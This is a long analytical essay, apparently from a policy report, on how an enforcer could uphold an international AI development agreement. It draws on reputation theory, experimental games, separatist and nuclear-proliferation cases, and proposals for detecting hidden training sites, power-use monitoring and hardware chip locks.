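A small state can also have a reputation worth protecting. In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) argues that strong states often fail when they threaten much weaker ones because a state that gives in to one demand may invite more, so it has a reason to resist even when resisting is painful. A strong state could offset this by asking for less or offering something in return. But Sechser argues that military strength makes a challenger more likely to underestimate how much the target values its reputation, and so to offer too little. He illustrates this with the Soviet demands on Finland in 1939. Finland refused them although it was far weaker, and the Soviet Union invaded that November.

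Suppose an enforcer orders a small state to give up a data centre worth 10 to it. If the state refuses, it has a 60 per cent chance of losing 25 to punishment, an expected loss of 15, so it should give up the data centre. But if it expects giving in to bring two more demands of the same size, it would lose 30 in total by giving in, so it should refuse. The enforcer may consider only the first demand and conclude that the state is being irrational.

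*Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining* (Sechser 2018) finds that targets give in more readily when they do not expect further challenges, which fits this reasoning. A state should find it easier to obey a rule that applies to everyone than a demand aimed at it alone, since obeying the rule need not suggest that it will yield to anything else. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) describes a similar distinction between deterrent threats, which aim to preserve the status quo, and compellent threats, which aim to change it. Scholars generally think compellence is harder, and one suggested reason is that yielding invites further demands. Under an AI agreement, the small state would probably resist an order to dismantle a finished data centre, which is compellent, more than a warning not to start an illegal training run, which is deterrent.

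Harsh punishment can also undermine the promise that complying will keep a state safe. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) argues that coercion needs this promise as well as a threat, and that power makes a state's threats more believable but its promises of restraint less so. Brown University's summary of Pauly's 2025 book *The Art of Coercion* calls this the "assurance dilemma".

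A state deciding whether to break the agreement should compare its chance of being punished if it does with its chance of the same punishment if it does not. It complies only if the difference is greater than its temptation to cheat. Suppose the chances are 0.7 and 0.1 and the temptation is 0.5. The difference is 0.6, so the state complies. An enforcer then punishes a small state on doubtful evidence. The chance of punishment after a breach rises to 0.8, but the chance for an innocent state rises to 0.4. The difference falls to 0.4, so the state now has reason to cheat. The enforcer has a stronger reputation for punishing but deters less. The draft agreement's rule that Protective Actions must end once the threat has gone helps, as long as other states believe it will be followed.

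### Keeping enough strength for the next challenger

A fight with one violator can also use up resources the enforcer needs against the next. In Treisman's model, a central power faces two challengers in turn. Fighting reduces its payoff by a fixed amount, and it recovers what is at stake only if it is strong.

Suppose the stake in each dispute is 15, a fight reduces each side's payoff by 10, and the challengers think the central power is 70 per cent likely to be strong. If fighting does not weaken it, a strong power benefits from fighting the first challenger. It recovers 15, less 10 for the fight, and the second challenger then concedes its 15 without a fight, for a total gain of 20.

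Now suppose that the first fight halves what the central power could recover in a second, to 7.5. A second fight would cost more than it recovered, so even a strong power would not fight twice. Knowing this, the second challenger challenges, and the central power gains 5. If the central power had let the first challenge pass, the second challenger would have faced a 70 per cent chance of losing 25 (the stake plus the cost of a fight), an expected loss of 17.5. It would have conceded instead, losing 15, and the central power would have gained 15. A weak power can also gain 15 by letting the first challenge pass, and this doesn't reveal that it is weak, because a strong power would do the same.

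This works only if the challengers already think the central power is more likely to be strong than weak. If they start with the 10 per cent belief used in earlier examples, letting the first breach pass would not deter the second challenger either. Challengers might well start closer to 10 per cent than to 70 when facing a government that has never enforced an AI agreement.

In Treisman's model, the case for conceding to the first challenger is stronger the less the second one minds a fight. An enforcer that expected a contest with a superpower would therefore have a reason to go easy on a middle power, to save its strength. The argument is weaker for the smallest states, because punishing them would use up little of that strength. It also depends on which resources enforcement requires. Munitions, stockpiles of scarce materials and the patience of allies all run down with use, but seizing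 a violator's chips might leave the enforcer better off. Treisman notes that conceding is never worthwhile if fighting strengthens the winner.

Treisman illustrates the model with two empires, though he says they do not test it. Britain backed down in three disputes with the United States between 1895 and 1902, partly because it needed its forces elsewhere. The Boer War tied up 300,000 troops at its height. The first retreat did not embolden France, which gave way to Britain at Fashoda, in Sudan, in 1898. In the 1620s, Spain fought almost everywhere to protect its reputation. Its intervention in northern Italy drained money from the war against the Dutch, on which spending fell from 39 million florins in 1621–25 to 29 million in 1626–30. The Dutch stepped up their attacks, captured the Spanish treasure fleet in 1628 and took Pernambuco in Brazil in 1630. Treisman chose both cases because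 they fit the model, and both outcomes had other causes, but Spain's experience is hard to explain if fighting one challenger reliably deters the rest.

### A target that can hit back

Since 2025 the United States and China have shown how quickly a strong state can retaliate when another punishes it. In December 2024 China had banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to America, a move widely seen as retaliation for American limits on chip technology. When President Trump announced tariffs on most trading partners in April 2025, China began restricting exports of seven rare earths, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). These metals go into electric motors, weapons and advanced chips. In 2024 China produced 91 per cent of the world's refined supply of the rare earths used in magnets, according to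 International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026).

In October 2025 Beijing went further, telling foreign companies that they would need its permission to export goods containing more than 0.1 per cent of restricted Chinese material, according to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare*. Trump threatened a 100 per cent duty on Chinese goods and a ban on critical software, but within weeks he and Xi Jinping agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea. China suspended the October rules for a year and kept the April licences. The United States cut its average tariff on Chinese goods from 57 to 47 per cent. It also postponed a rule that would have blacklisted subsidiaries majority-owned by Chinese companies, according to Antena 3's *China ridică temporar restricțiile*.

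Washington did not give way on everything. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* reported that Trump said America would still not sell Nvidia's latest Blackwell chips to China. Both governments gave some ground and kept the means to restart the dispute. The outcome looks more like two governments discovering each other's limits than like the war of attrition, in which a side that gives in once loses every later round.

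The truce has since come under strain. In early November 2026 Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, urged China to carry out its Busan commitments "fully and immediately", and a former senior official told The National that some in the American government thought China had overpromised and underdelivered. China's rare-earth exports to the United States in the first half of 2026 were about 20 per cent below their 2022–24 average, according to customs data in 24tv.ua's *Торгова війна на паузі*. This dispute is the closest the conflict has come to a test of enforcement, because one party accused the other of breaking an agreement. Within days the two sides extended the truce to 10 January 2027.

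On 25 November the United States proposed a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, rising to as much as 40 per cent if talks go badly. The proposal covers 14 economies, and its legal ground is excess manufacturing capacity rather than broken promises, according to National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026). China reserved the right to take "necessary measures" but also asked Washington to speed up a separate deal on mutual tariff cuts, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. additional tariffs on China, other economies* (2026). In July it had condemned an earlier round of tariffs without retaliating, according to Xu's *China condemns US over new Section 301 tariffs* (2026). In early December the new tariffs were still a proposal that could take effect in February or March, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in Fakti's *New US Tariffs Threaten Truce with China*. China's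 suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and the other materials runs out on 27 January.

Washington and Beijing might each bear more harm to stop a dangerous AI project than they would in their tariff dispute, since neither thinks the other's tariffs could end in catastrophe. But they would have much the same measures available. If Washington cut off chips or trade to punish an illegal training run, Beijing could stop supplying minerals that American chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. *Contra Schelling* (2025) calls the relationship an "asymmetric parity", in which each country depends on the other in overlapping ways and Cold War methods of coercion work less well.

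An enforcer can reduce that dependence through new mines and refineries elsewhere, or larger stockpiles. In the three-state example, punishing the superpower costs 10, and observers put the chance that the enforcer would do it at 17 per cent. If these measures cut the cost to 6, observers would put the chance at 50 per cent. Punishing the small state and the middle power instead could raise it from 17 per cent to only 22 per cent.

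## Evidence from contests with few challengers

Under the model, a defender should fight more readily when more challengers are still to come, and each fight should help keep later challengers away. Researchers have tested these predictions on people playing for money and on governments facing separatists. The nearest precedent for an AI agreement is the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, because the states that tried to build a bomb were few and ranged from superpowers to small dictatorships.

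### Playing for money

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, used a lending game with the same logic as the chain store game. One borrower meets eight lenders in turn. Each lender decides whether to make a loan, and a borrower who gets one decides whether to repay it. Everyone sees what happened in earlier rounds. Most borrowers earn more on a given loan by defaulting, but the experimenters set the payoffs so that a small, announced share earn more by repaying. The borrower is like the chain store, and repaying is like fighting an entrant, because it means a loss now that may bring gains in later rounds.

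The model predicts that ordinary borrowers will repay in the early rounds and default more often as the end approaches. After many repetitions people played roughly this way, but borrowers kept repaying until later in the game, and repaid more often, than the model predicted. Camerer and Weigelt calculated that this would be rational if lenders had come to the experiment with a "homemade" belief that there was a 17 per cent chance, on top of the announced share, that the borrower preferred to repay.

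A belief of that size would matter a great deal when challengers are few. With a temptation of 0.5 and an initial belief of 0.1 that the enforcer is tough, it takes four possible challenges to deter the first violator. If possible violators privately added 17 percentage points to that belief, two would be enough.

There is little basis for applying the figure to governments, though. Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, fitted several amended versions of the theory to other researchers' results. Some accounted well for the players' departures from the original theory, but the size of the amendment they needed was not consistent across experiments.

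In the original model, a store that gives in once permanently reveals its weakness. Schmidt's own amendment assumes that players expect occasional slips, so they may forgive one lapse by a store with a good record. If Schmidt is right, an enforcer with a good record could miss one breach, perhaps because its intelligence came late, and still keep much of its reputation.

Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994), in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, tested the chain-store game with one monopolist and eight entrants. Weak monopolists often fought every early entrant, even in sessions where the experimenters had created no strong monopolists to imitate. Jung and colleagues still rejected several of Kreps and Wilson's predictions. Bruttel and Glöckner (2017) object that the game gave players so few choices that its results reveal little about real markets. They mention a classroom experiment with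 a fuller market, in which the dominant firm only sometimes gained a monopoly.

Neither experiment varied the number of challengers, but *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building* (Tingley and Walter, 2011) did, using students at Princeton University. Some defenders faced four entrants and others faced eight. The entrants knew that one defender in three was tough. A weak defender earned 300 points when an entrant stayed out, 160 when it let one in and 70 when it fought. It therefore gained 140 points by deterring an entrant and lost 90 by fighting one, which makes *a* about 1.56 (140 ÷ 90). An indifferent entrant should then stay out 64 per cent of the time (1 ÷ 1.56) and enter 36 per cent of the time.

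| Behaviour | Prediction | What players did |
|---|---|---|
| First entrant of four | Enters 36% of the time | Entered more than 80% of the time |
| First entrant of eight | Never enters | Entered about as often as in the shorter game |
| Weak defender facing the first entrant of eight | Always fights | Usually gave in at first, and still did so about half the time after practice |
| Weak defender near the end of either game | Gives in more and more often | Kept fighting until the second-to-last round |

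Tingley and Walter found that weak defenders were more willing to fight when they would face later entrants. With a single entrant, they chose to fight only 8 per cent of the time. But defenders facing eight entrants were 24 percentage points less likely to fight the first one than defenders facing four, although the model predicts that a longer future encourages fighting. In both the four-entrant and eight-entrant games, reputations began to deter entry around the third round, when most entrants stayed away from a defender that had never given in.

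Players also fought too long. In Jung and colleagues' game, half of the inexperienced weak monopolists who had not yet given in fought in the second-to-last round, and Tingley and Walter's defenders showed this tendency even more strongly. Tingley and Walter suggest that players had little chance to learn from this mistake because it cost them little, and that some people dislike looking weak. One student advised fighting in the first three of four rounds and giving in during the last, when nobody would see.

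Nearly half of the defenders never tried to build a reputation. Several explained afterwards that giving in earned 160 points and fighting earned 70, which is correct for a single round but ignores the later ones. Some entrants seem to have resented the rules. Staying out gave them 95 points while the defender collected 300, and Tingley and Walter think some may have entered partly to narrow the gap. A middle power that had to give up frontier AI while two superpowers kept their existing models might feel similar resentment.

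Defenders who fought the first entrant earned less in that round than those who gave in, but more in later rounds. This is the best laboratory evidence that punishing early benefits the defender. It isn't conclusive, because the students who understood the value of fighting early may have been better players overall. They were also playing for $18 to $30, and Tingley and Walter warn against assuming that state leaders would behave the same way.

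### Governments facing separatists

A government that faces separatists has far more at stake, and its possible challengers are often few enough to count. *Building Reputation* (Walter 2006) compared separatist movements around the world between 1956 and 2002. Governments were less likely to accommodate a movement if their country had more ethnic groups, any of which might make the next demand, and if the land that might later be disputed was worth more in total. Governments that had refused one movement were also less likely to face a second or third. *Reputation and Civil War* (Walter 2009) argued that Indonesia fought in East Timor and Aceh to show its other minorities how much they would lose by trying to secede.

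Sambanis, Germann and Schädel (2018), in *SDM*, rebuilt the data and found 464 self-determination movements in 120 countries between 1945 and 2012. Walter's main test uses 86 movements in 51 countries. The older list Walter drew on left out many movements, especially peaceful ones and those in rich countries, and Walter had to drop others for lack of information.

Sambanis and colleagues also disagreed with Walter about what governments had conceded. Walter scored each government's most generous response from 0 (nothing) through minor reform and territorial autonomy to 3 (independence). Of the 51 movements in both samples, Walter scored 59 per cent as receiving nothing, while Sambanis and colleagues put the share at 4 per cent, or 16 per cent on a stricter definition. Walter recorded no concession to the Nagas and the Tripuris, although India gave each group its own state, and none to the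 Eritreans, who became independent.

When Sambanis and colleagues put their own scores into Walter's model, they could no longer distinguish the effect of the number of ethnic groups from zero. Leaving out India, which supplied almost a tenth of the cases, also halved the original effect and made it statistically insignificant. In their own random sample of 101 movements, governments with more ethnic groups were, if anything, more accommodating.

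Sambanis and colleagues define concessions broadly, including promises that governments kept only in part and an offer of power-sharing that the Chechens rejected. The stricter definition excludes such cases and gives the same result, so objecting to the broad definition doesn't save Walter's finding. But they tested only whether governments with many possible challengers refuse more often, which is half of the argument. An enforcer would also want to know whether refusing keeps challengers away.

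Bormann and Savun's *Reputation, Concessions, and Territorial Civil War* studied that question from the challengers' side. Their data cover 723 ethnic groups in 120 states between 1946 and 2013. The average government excluded about four groups from power, so most of these contests had few challengers. Bormann and Savun expected other groups to learn from a concession only if it rewarded rebellion and those groups had grievances of their own.

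The results mostly support this. When a government gave one group autonomy after an armed conflict, other groups became more likely to start a war over territory. Autonomy granted without fighting had no such effect. Nearly all the extra risk came from groups that had neither autonomy nor a share in central government. Their chance of starting a war in the first year after the concession rose by more than 2.5 percentage points, a large increase for such a rare event. The effect almost disappeared within ten years, although some of that decline follows from Bormann and Savun's assumption that a concession loses half its influence every three years.

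In the 1950s India's government under Nehru made concessions on language and state borders only to moderates who rejected violence, and the movements that followed were largely peaceful. From the late 1960s Indira Gandhi negotiated with extremists to weaken rivals in her own party, and armed movements spread in the north-east. In 1989 a rebel leader from the Bodo people said they chose violence because Delhi negotiated only with groups that showed force.

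The estimate for peaceful concessions is imprecise, and its difference from the estimate for concessions after fighting passes only a lenient statistical test. Bormann and Savun also counted only wars, so peaceful concessions may have prompted many more peaceful demands that their study missed.

If this account is right, an enforcer can grant some requests and still look tough. Suppose a middle power wants to train a medical model above the compute limit. If the council grants it an exemption beforehand, other states learn that they can get exemptions by asking, but if the council raises the limit after the model has been trained, they learn that breaking the rule works. The states that benefit least from AI under the agreement are the most likely to act on that second lesson.

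This rule is narrower than the chain-store model's, and Sambanis and colleagues suspect that reputations have further limits. They think governments worry about setting a precedent only when the next challenger will resemble the present one in strength and legal status. For example, if the United States let Puerto Rico become independent, that would not necessarily encourage Texas to seek independence.

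### The spread of nuclear weapons

Roughly thirty states have explored or sought nuclear weapons, and nine have them. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller asked whether the threat of American sanctions had deterred other states from starting weapons programmes. He combined a statistical analysis of countries from 1950 to 2000 with a record of American sanctions and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan, two allies that gave up their programmes under American pressure.

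Miller dates the credible threat of US sanctions to the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that cut off aid to countries acquiring certain nuclear technology and the United States began to impose sanctions regularly. He found that sanctions rarely stopped a programme already under way, but states that depended heavily on the United States for trade or protection became less likely to start one.

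Sanctions can therefore look much less effective than they are. Suppose twenty governments consider building a bomb, and fifteen of them drop the idea because they depend on American trade. The other five go ahead and continue despite sanctions. Anyone counting only the sanctions imposed would find five failures and no successes, although the threat had worked in three-quarters of the cases.

It is harder to tell how much of this deterrence came from reputation. Governments may have believed the threat because they had seen Washington carry it out, or because the new laws required Washington to do so. Suppliers of nuclear equipment also tightened their export rules in the 1970s, and most states joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Both changes would have discouraged new programmes anyway.

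Some doubt about enforcement remained despite the laws. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 over its nuclear programme, then waived the rule in 1981 because it wanted Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. Other governments could see that Washington would overlook a breach when it needed the violator for something else.

The best-known cases since then involve four governments that depended little on the United States. The table covers their histories through the end of 2025.

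| State | Nuclear programme | What other states did | What happened to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Advanced secretly in the 1980s; inspectors dismantled it after 1991 | Israel bombed a reactor in 1981; an American-led coalition invaded in 2003 | The invaders overthrew it |
| Libya | Bought enrichment equipment; gave it up in December 2003 | Lifted sanctions; NATO bombed its forces during the 2011 uprising | Rebels overthrew it |
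| North Korea | Left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003; first tested a bomb in 2006 | Imposed sanctions but did not attack | Still in power |
| Iran | Enriched uranium close to weapons grade but built no known weapon | Imposed sanctions; Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025 | Still in power |

The invasion of Iraq comes closest, among the cases on this list, to punishing one state as a warning to others. Libya renounced its weapons nine months later, and American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped designing a warhead in the autumn of 2003. An advocate of such punishment could fairly cite both as evidence that it deters.

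But Libya had been trying to escape sanctions for years and had offered to discuss its weapons programmes as early as 1999. In October 2003, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, so Libya's leaders knew others had discovered their secret. Iran's nuclear sites had become public knowledge in 2002, and Iran kept its enrichment programme after it stopped work on a warhead.

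North Korea drew the opposite conclusion from the invasion of Iraq. It had announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, before the invasion. In April its foreign ministry said the war showed that only a powerful military deterrent could prevent an attack. North Korea could also shell Seoul, so punishing it would have been far more dangerous than punishing Iraq.

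Iraq was also a poor example because the invaders justified the war by claiming that it had kept its banned weapons, but they found no active nuclear programme. Other governments therefore had reason to doubt that disarming would keep them safe.

Libya's later history strengthened this doubt. When NATO began bombing Libya in March 2011, North Korea's foreign ministry said the disarmament deal had been a trick to make the country defenceless. This is unusually direct evidence of one government learning from another's treatment, though North Korea wanted its weapons regardless and had an incentive to make this claim.

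Iran's experience made compliance look like an even worse choice. In 2015 it agreed to strict limits on uranium enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. International inspectors reported that it was complying, but the United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and by 2021 was enriching to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent typical of weapons.

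In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran, and the United States then bombed three nuclear sites. UN sanctions returned that September. Before the attacks, inspectors estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. At the end of the year they still could not verify what had happened to it. An enforcer that bombed an illegal data centre might face the same problem, because copies of a model's weights are much easier to hide than uranium.

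The strikes on Iran made it more believable that Washington would use force against a middle power. But together with North Korea's experience, they also suggest that a state is in more danger of attack before its project is complete than after. A government that is halfway to a forbidden system, and has seen enforcers attack states that disarmed, may doubt that abandoning the project would make it much safer. If so, the threat of attack does little to stop it.

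The four cases can't settle which lesson is stronger, because they differ in too many ways and governments rarely publish their real reasons. But the cases give little support to the idea that punishing one violator has the same effect on all the others.

### What backing down invites

Disputes between states in general provide a larger sample. In *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo statistically analysed records of militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. They found that states that had backed down in the past were more likely to face new challenges. Mercer and Press mostly studied crises that were already under way, which may be why they found less evidence of this effect.

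The finding supports the claim that letting a challenge pass can invite others. It does not show that backing down was the cause, because states that back down may also be weaker or less interested in the issue, either of which would attract challengers anyway. Statistical controls can remove only the part of this difference that researchers can measure.

The effect also seems to depend on how much the disputes have in common. In the working paper *International Reputation with Changing Resolve*, Sartori (2016) summarises earlier research, including Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's, as showing that past conduct mostly affects later disputes linked to the original one, such as by a shared region or opponent. Sartori offers an explanation using a model of two successive disputes in which a state's hidden willingness to fight only partly carries over.

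If a state's willingness to fight changes too much between disputes, its conduct in one is a poor guide to its conduct in the next. But some change gives a resolute government more reason to demonstrate its resolve, because it may be less resolute next time and could then rely on its reputation. For example, an enforcer that expected an election to bring in a more cautious government would have more reason to act firmly beforehand.

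Sartori also finds that reputations are more likely to form when the same two states expect to face each other again, because the challenger then benefits from learning how resolute its opponent is and will risk more to find out. This suggests that Washington and Beijing would learn more about each other from repeated dealings than from a series of actions against small states.

In the model, standing firm in a minor dispute does not build a reputation for resolve if everyone expects a much bigger dispute later. The reputation is then so valuable that even an irresolute government would reject any offer the challenger would make rather than lose it, so its conduct no longer sets it apart from a resolute one. Sartori argues that, insofar as American leaders fought the Korean War with future crises in Europe in mind, their actions were unlikely to earn them a reputation for resolve. Punishing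 a small state for a million-dollar training run as practice for confronting a superpower would have the same weakness if the superpower's project were plainly in view.

### How close these contests come to an AI agreement

None of these contests has all three of the features that make an AI agreement difficult.

| Contest | Possible challengers | Could a challenger match the defender's power? | Could one lost round settle everything? |
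|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory games | Four or eight | Power plays no part | No |
| Separatist movements | About four excluded groups in the average country | Rarely | Rarely |
| Nuclear programmes | About thirty states over eighty years | The Soviet Union, and later China | Not so far |
| AI agreement, most serious breaches | Perhaps two or three states | Yes | Possibly |

The laboratory games come closest to matching the small number of states that could violate an AI agreement. They suggest that people will fight to build a reputation even when they face only four challengers, and that they fight more than the model predicts for so few. But the first entrants came in anyway, and deterrence began to work only around the third. If the first breach might be decisive, a reputation that takes two rounds to establish comes too late. With practice, defenders learned to fight earlier, but entrants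 kept testing them.

Separatist conflicts are a better guide to how an enforcer should treat small and middle powers. In both cases, a much stronger party defends a rule against weaker ones that watch each other closely, and it can usually survive a loss. The findings on concessions carry over most easily, because they concern what the observers want and what they have seen succeed. They matter less for a breach that could be decisive, since a government that loses one province can still fight for the next, while an enforcer might not recover from such a breach.

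Miller's findings apply most directly to states that rely on American technology and protection. They would probably be even more vulnerable under an AI agreement, because American companies own so much of the world's AI computing power. Germany or South Korea would have much to lose from openly breaching one. Miller found no comparable deterrent for states that could manage without the United States, and China could do so more easily than any of the four governments in the table.

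The nuclear record has the least evidence on the most important question, which is whether enforcement deters superpowers. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 and China in 1964, before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed, and nobody attacked either country to prevent it. No enforcer has since punished a great power for building nuclear weapons. Observers have therefore had no chance to learn how a superpower would treat another that broke a nonproliferation agreement, and there is no case in which punishing a weaker state kept a superpower from building nuclear weapons.

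## Enforcement that does not rest on reputation, and where making an example still pays

An enforcer deciding whether to punish a breach has to weigh the cost against two gains: its direct stake in the case, and the harm it avoids if later breaches become less likely. Punishing pays when

S + N × r × D > C,

where S is the direct stake, N the number of later opportunities to break the agreement, r the fall in the chance of a breach at each one, D the damage such a breach would do, and C the cost of punishing.

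Suppose an enforcer loses 10 units by punishing a breach and has a direct stake of 2 units in doing so. Each later breach would do 20 units of damage, and punishing this one makes each of them 5 percentage points less likely. Each later opportunity for a breach therefore adds 1 unit to the gains from punishing, so the enforcer needs eight of them to break even. If only two remain, it loses 10 units and gains 4. With a direct stake of 15, it should punish even if no other state will ever know.

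| Direct stake | Later opportunities needed if each breach becomes 5 points less likely | Needed if each becomes 20 points less likely |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 10 or more | none | none |

With two opportunities left, making an example would have to shift each later decision by 20 points. In the three-state case, punishing the small state raised the superpower's estimate of its own risk by less than 2 points.

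A very large danger can dominate the calculation of whether to punish a small state. If a superpower's breach would do 1,000 units of damage, making it one percentage point less likely prevents 10 units of expected damage, which would outweigh the harm of the punishment itself. This reasoning could justify almost any punishment, and it depends on a change in a rival's intentions that is too small for any government to measure. Punishing a small state could even make the superpower's breach more likely, by using up strength the enforcer needs later or persuading the superpower to hide its project better. If the superpower already values the breach more than it fears the penalty, the punishment would not change the odds at all.

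The rule also leaves out other uses of the same resources. If the enforcer spent the 10 on inspections that made each of the two remaining breaches 30 percentage points less likely to go ahead, it would gain 12. MIRI distinguishes deterrence by punishment, which threatens a penalty, from deterrence by denial, which makes the forbidden act likely to fail. Denial doesn't depend on what other states have seen the enforcer do.

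### Finding a project while there is time to stop it

If a state has to build a data centre before it can train a model, other states have time to react. Because the fastest builds take 4 to 12 months, Finke recommends that a party give four months' notice before leaving an agreement. That is shorter than the notice period in about 70 per cent of the 86 international agreements in an earlier comparison.

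Those months also give inspectors time to find a violator's secret project. Suppose again that training takes three months and inspectors have a 30 per cent chance of finding the project in any month. The table shows the violator's chance of finishing before anyone can stop it.

| Construction before training | If stopping the project takes one month | If stopping it takes three months |
|---|---|---|
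| None | 49% | 100% |
| 4 months | 12% | 24% |
| 12 months | 0.7% | 1.4% |

When success is worth five times the loss from punishment, a breach is worth trying if it has more than a 17 per cent chance of succeeding. A construction time of four months would therefore be enough to deter a breach, but only if the enforcer could stop the project within a month of finding it.

However, a steady 30 per cent chance is optimistic, because a site that has escaped notice for six months is probably well hidden. If half of all secret projects were hidden too well for inspectors ever to find, the 12 per cent in the table would rise to 56 per cent.

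How well a state can hide a site depends mostly on the site's size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable detection at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw around 10 megawatts. A site that large usually needs cooling towers, which look odd on a small building in satellite images. A 1,000-chip site can use the same kind of cooling equipment as hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. One automated classifier found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that.

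These limits assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. At the speeds used earlier, 10,000 of them would complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about four months.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking AI chips instead of searching for secret buildings, because only a few companies make the chips and one large training run can be spread over many small sites. A member of MIRI's staff guesses that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would still go unmonitored, and expects the number to fall as chips wear out.

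At known sites, inspectors could monitor the electricity supply. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests a method that looks for signs of training in five-minute stretches of a site's power use. Most attempts at concealment fail, and the rest slow the training or make it less efficient. Innocent activity sets off the alarm in 1 per cent of stretches, and even the best-hidden runs set it off several times as often. A day has 288 stretches, so an innocent site would set off about three alarms a day and a run detected at three times that rate would set off about nine, a difference that would be clear over a few days.

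None of this helps much against an open breach at a finished site. A state that expelled the inspectors and used 100,000 H100s could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 12 days, and the draft agreement's ordinary complaint procedure would take more than half of that time. Finding a violation also doesn't stop it, and Koopmanschap and Barten say explicitly that they do not cover what should happen after one is found.

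### Locks on the chips

Locks built into AI chips could reduce the need for a quick decision. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of small security circuits in each chip. Each circuit would check for a current, digitally signed licence and block essential operations without one. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would give each chip a fixed allowance of calculations, after which it would stop or slow down until an outside authority renewed the licence.

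Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe chips with a built-in processor that enforces agreed rules. Between rival powers, the main question is who signs updates to those rules, and in this design all the approving governments would have to sign each one. An update might last three months, and a chip that did not receive a new one by then would lock.

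Such a lock makes punishment easier, because the enforcer only has to withhold a signature. This lowers C in the decision rule. If C fell from 10 to 1, a direct stake of 2 would justify punishing even without an audience.

The same power invites blackmail. If every government's signature were essential, any of them could threaten to shut down the others' chips in an unrelated dispute. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority, or even one approver, extend the existing rules. For licences that can disable a particular user's chips, they suggest that one major state's signature could be enough. Suppose three powers can sign such licences:

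| Signatures a licence needs | Who could lock the chips of one of the three powers |
|---|---|
| Any one | Nobody, since it would sign for itself |
| Any two | The other two, acting together |
| All three | Either of the others, acting alone |

The arrangement that best protects a superpower from abuse therefore also protects it from punishment. If only the United States and China held keys, either each could shut down the other or neither could. Locks seem much more useful against states that hold no key.

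They would also help with chips that go missing. A government could claim that a shipment was lost at sea and install the chips at a secret site. If the chips needed a new licence every three months, other governments could refuse to renew it, and the chips would soon be useless whether or not the story was true.

Aarne and Petrie worry most that a state could find a secret way around the lock, refuse to sign updates for everyone else, and become the only power with working chips. They think even the possibility of this could make such rules unacceptable to important states. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a chip that permanently disables itself if anyone tampers with it, but no one has yet shown that this would stop a major intelligence service.

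Hardware locks are also some way off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes hardware enforcement as still largely theoretical, since new chips take years to design and longer to replace old ones. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about adding a secure processor to existing chips, which they think engineers could design and test in under two years. Without such retrofitting, the chips already in use would stay unlocked. If capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year and every new chip had a lock, unlocked chips would make up only 9 per cent of total capacity after two years. But those that had not worn out would still be enough for thousands of illegal training runs.

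### Penalties that start on their own

An enforcer can also arrange for a penalty to begin unless someone stops it. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, if a party complained, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. This meant no permanent member could protect Iran with a veto. Britain, France and Germany used the clause to bring the sanctions back in 2025, although Russia and China refused to recognise them.

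An AI agreement could make chip deliveries depend on a certificate that inspectors issue every three months. A state that expelled the inspectors would stop receiving chips without anybody having to propose a sanction.

The weak point of an automatic penalty is that the government can waive it. The enforcer that loses 10 by punishing and has a direct stake of 2 would be 8 better off waiving the penalty once it starts, and other states know this. The automatic rule helps only if the government would lose more than 8 by waiving the penalty, for instance because a waiver would need a public vote that the government might lose. Other states would also remember Washington's waiver for Pakistan.

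An automatic penalty can also hit the innocent. One of the decision rules in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* produced two false alarms in 2,000 day-long trials without any training. That is a good rate for deciding where to inspect. But if a government applied the rule every day to sixty large data centres and each alarm triggered sanctions, it would punish innocent sites about 22 times a year, which would weaken the reason to comply. Refusing entry to inspectors is a safer trigger because it is deliberate and visible to everyone.

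### Suspending one's own restraint

A state can enforce a bargain without a court by threatening to stop keeping its own side. Fearon's (1998) *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* gives the example of spy satellites. Each superpower had reason to leave the other's satellites alone, because if it shot one down it would lose its own. Under an AI agreement, the equivalent threat is to resume training if the other side does.

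Shortening a violator's head start makes a breach less attractive. Aarne and Petrie model two powers that can either keep to an agreement or race, where racing risks a catastrophe that harms both. They find that both could prefer to comply if winning is worth about one and a half times the present balance of power, the first to defect has at most a 75 per cent chance of winning, and the risk of catastrophe is at least 10 per cent.

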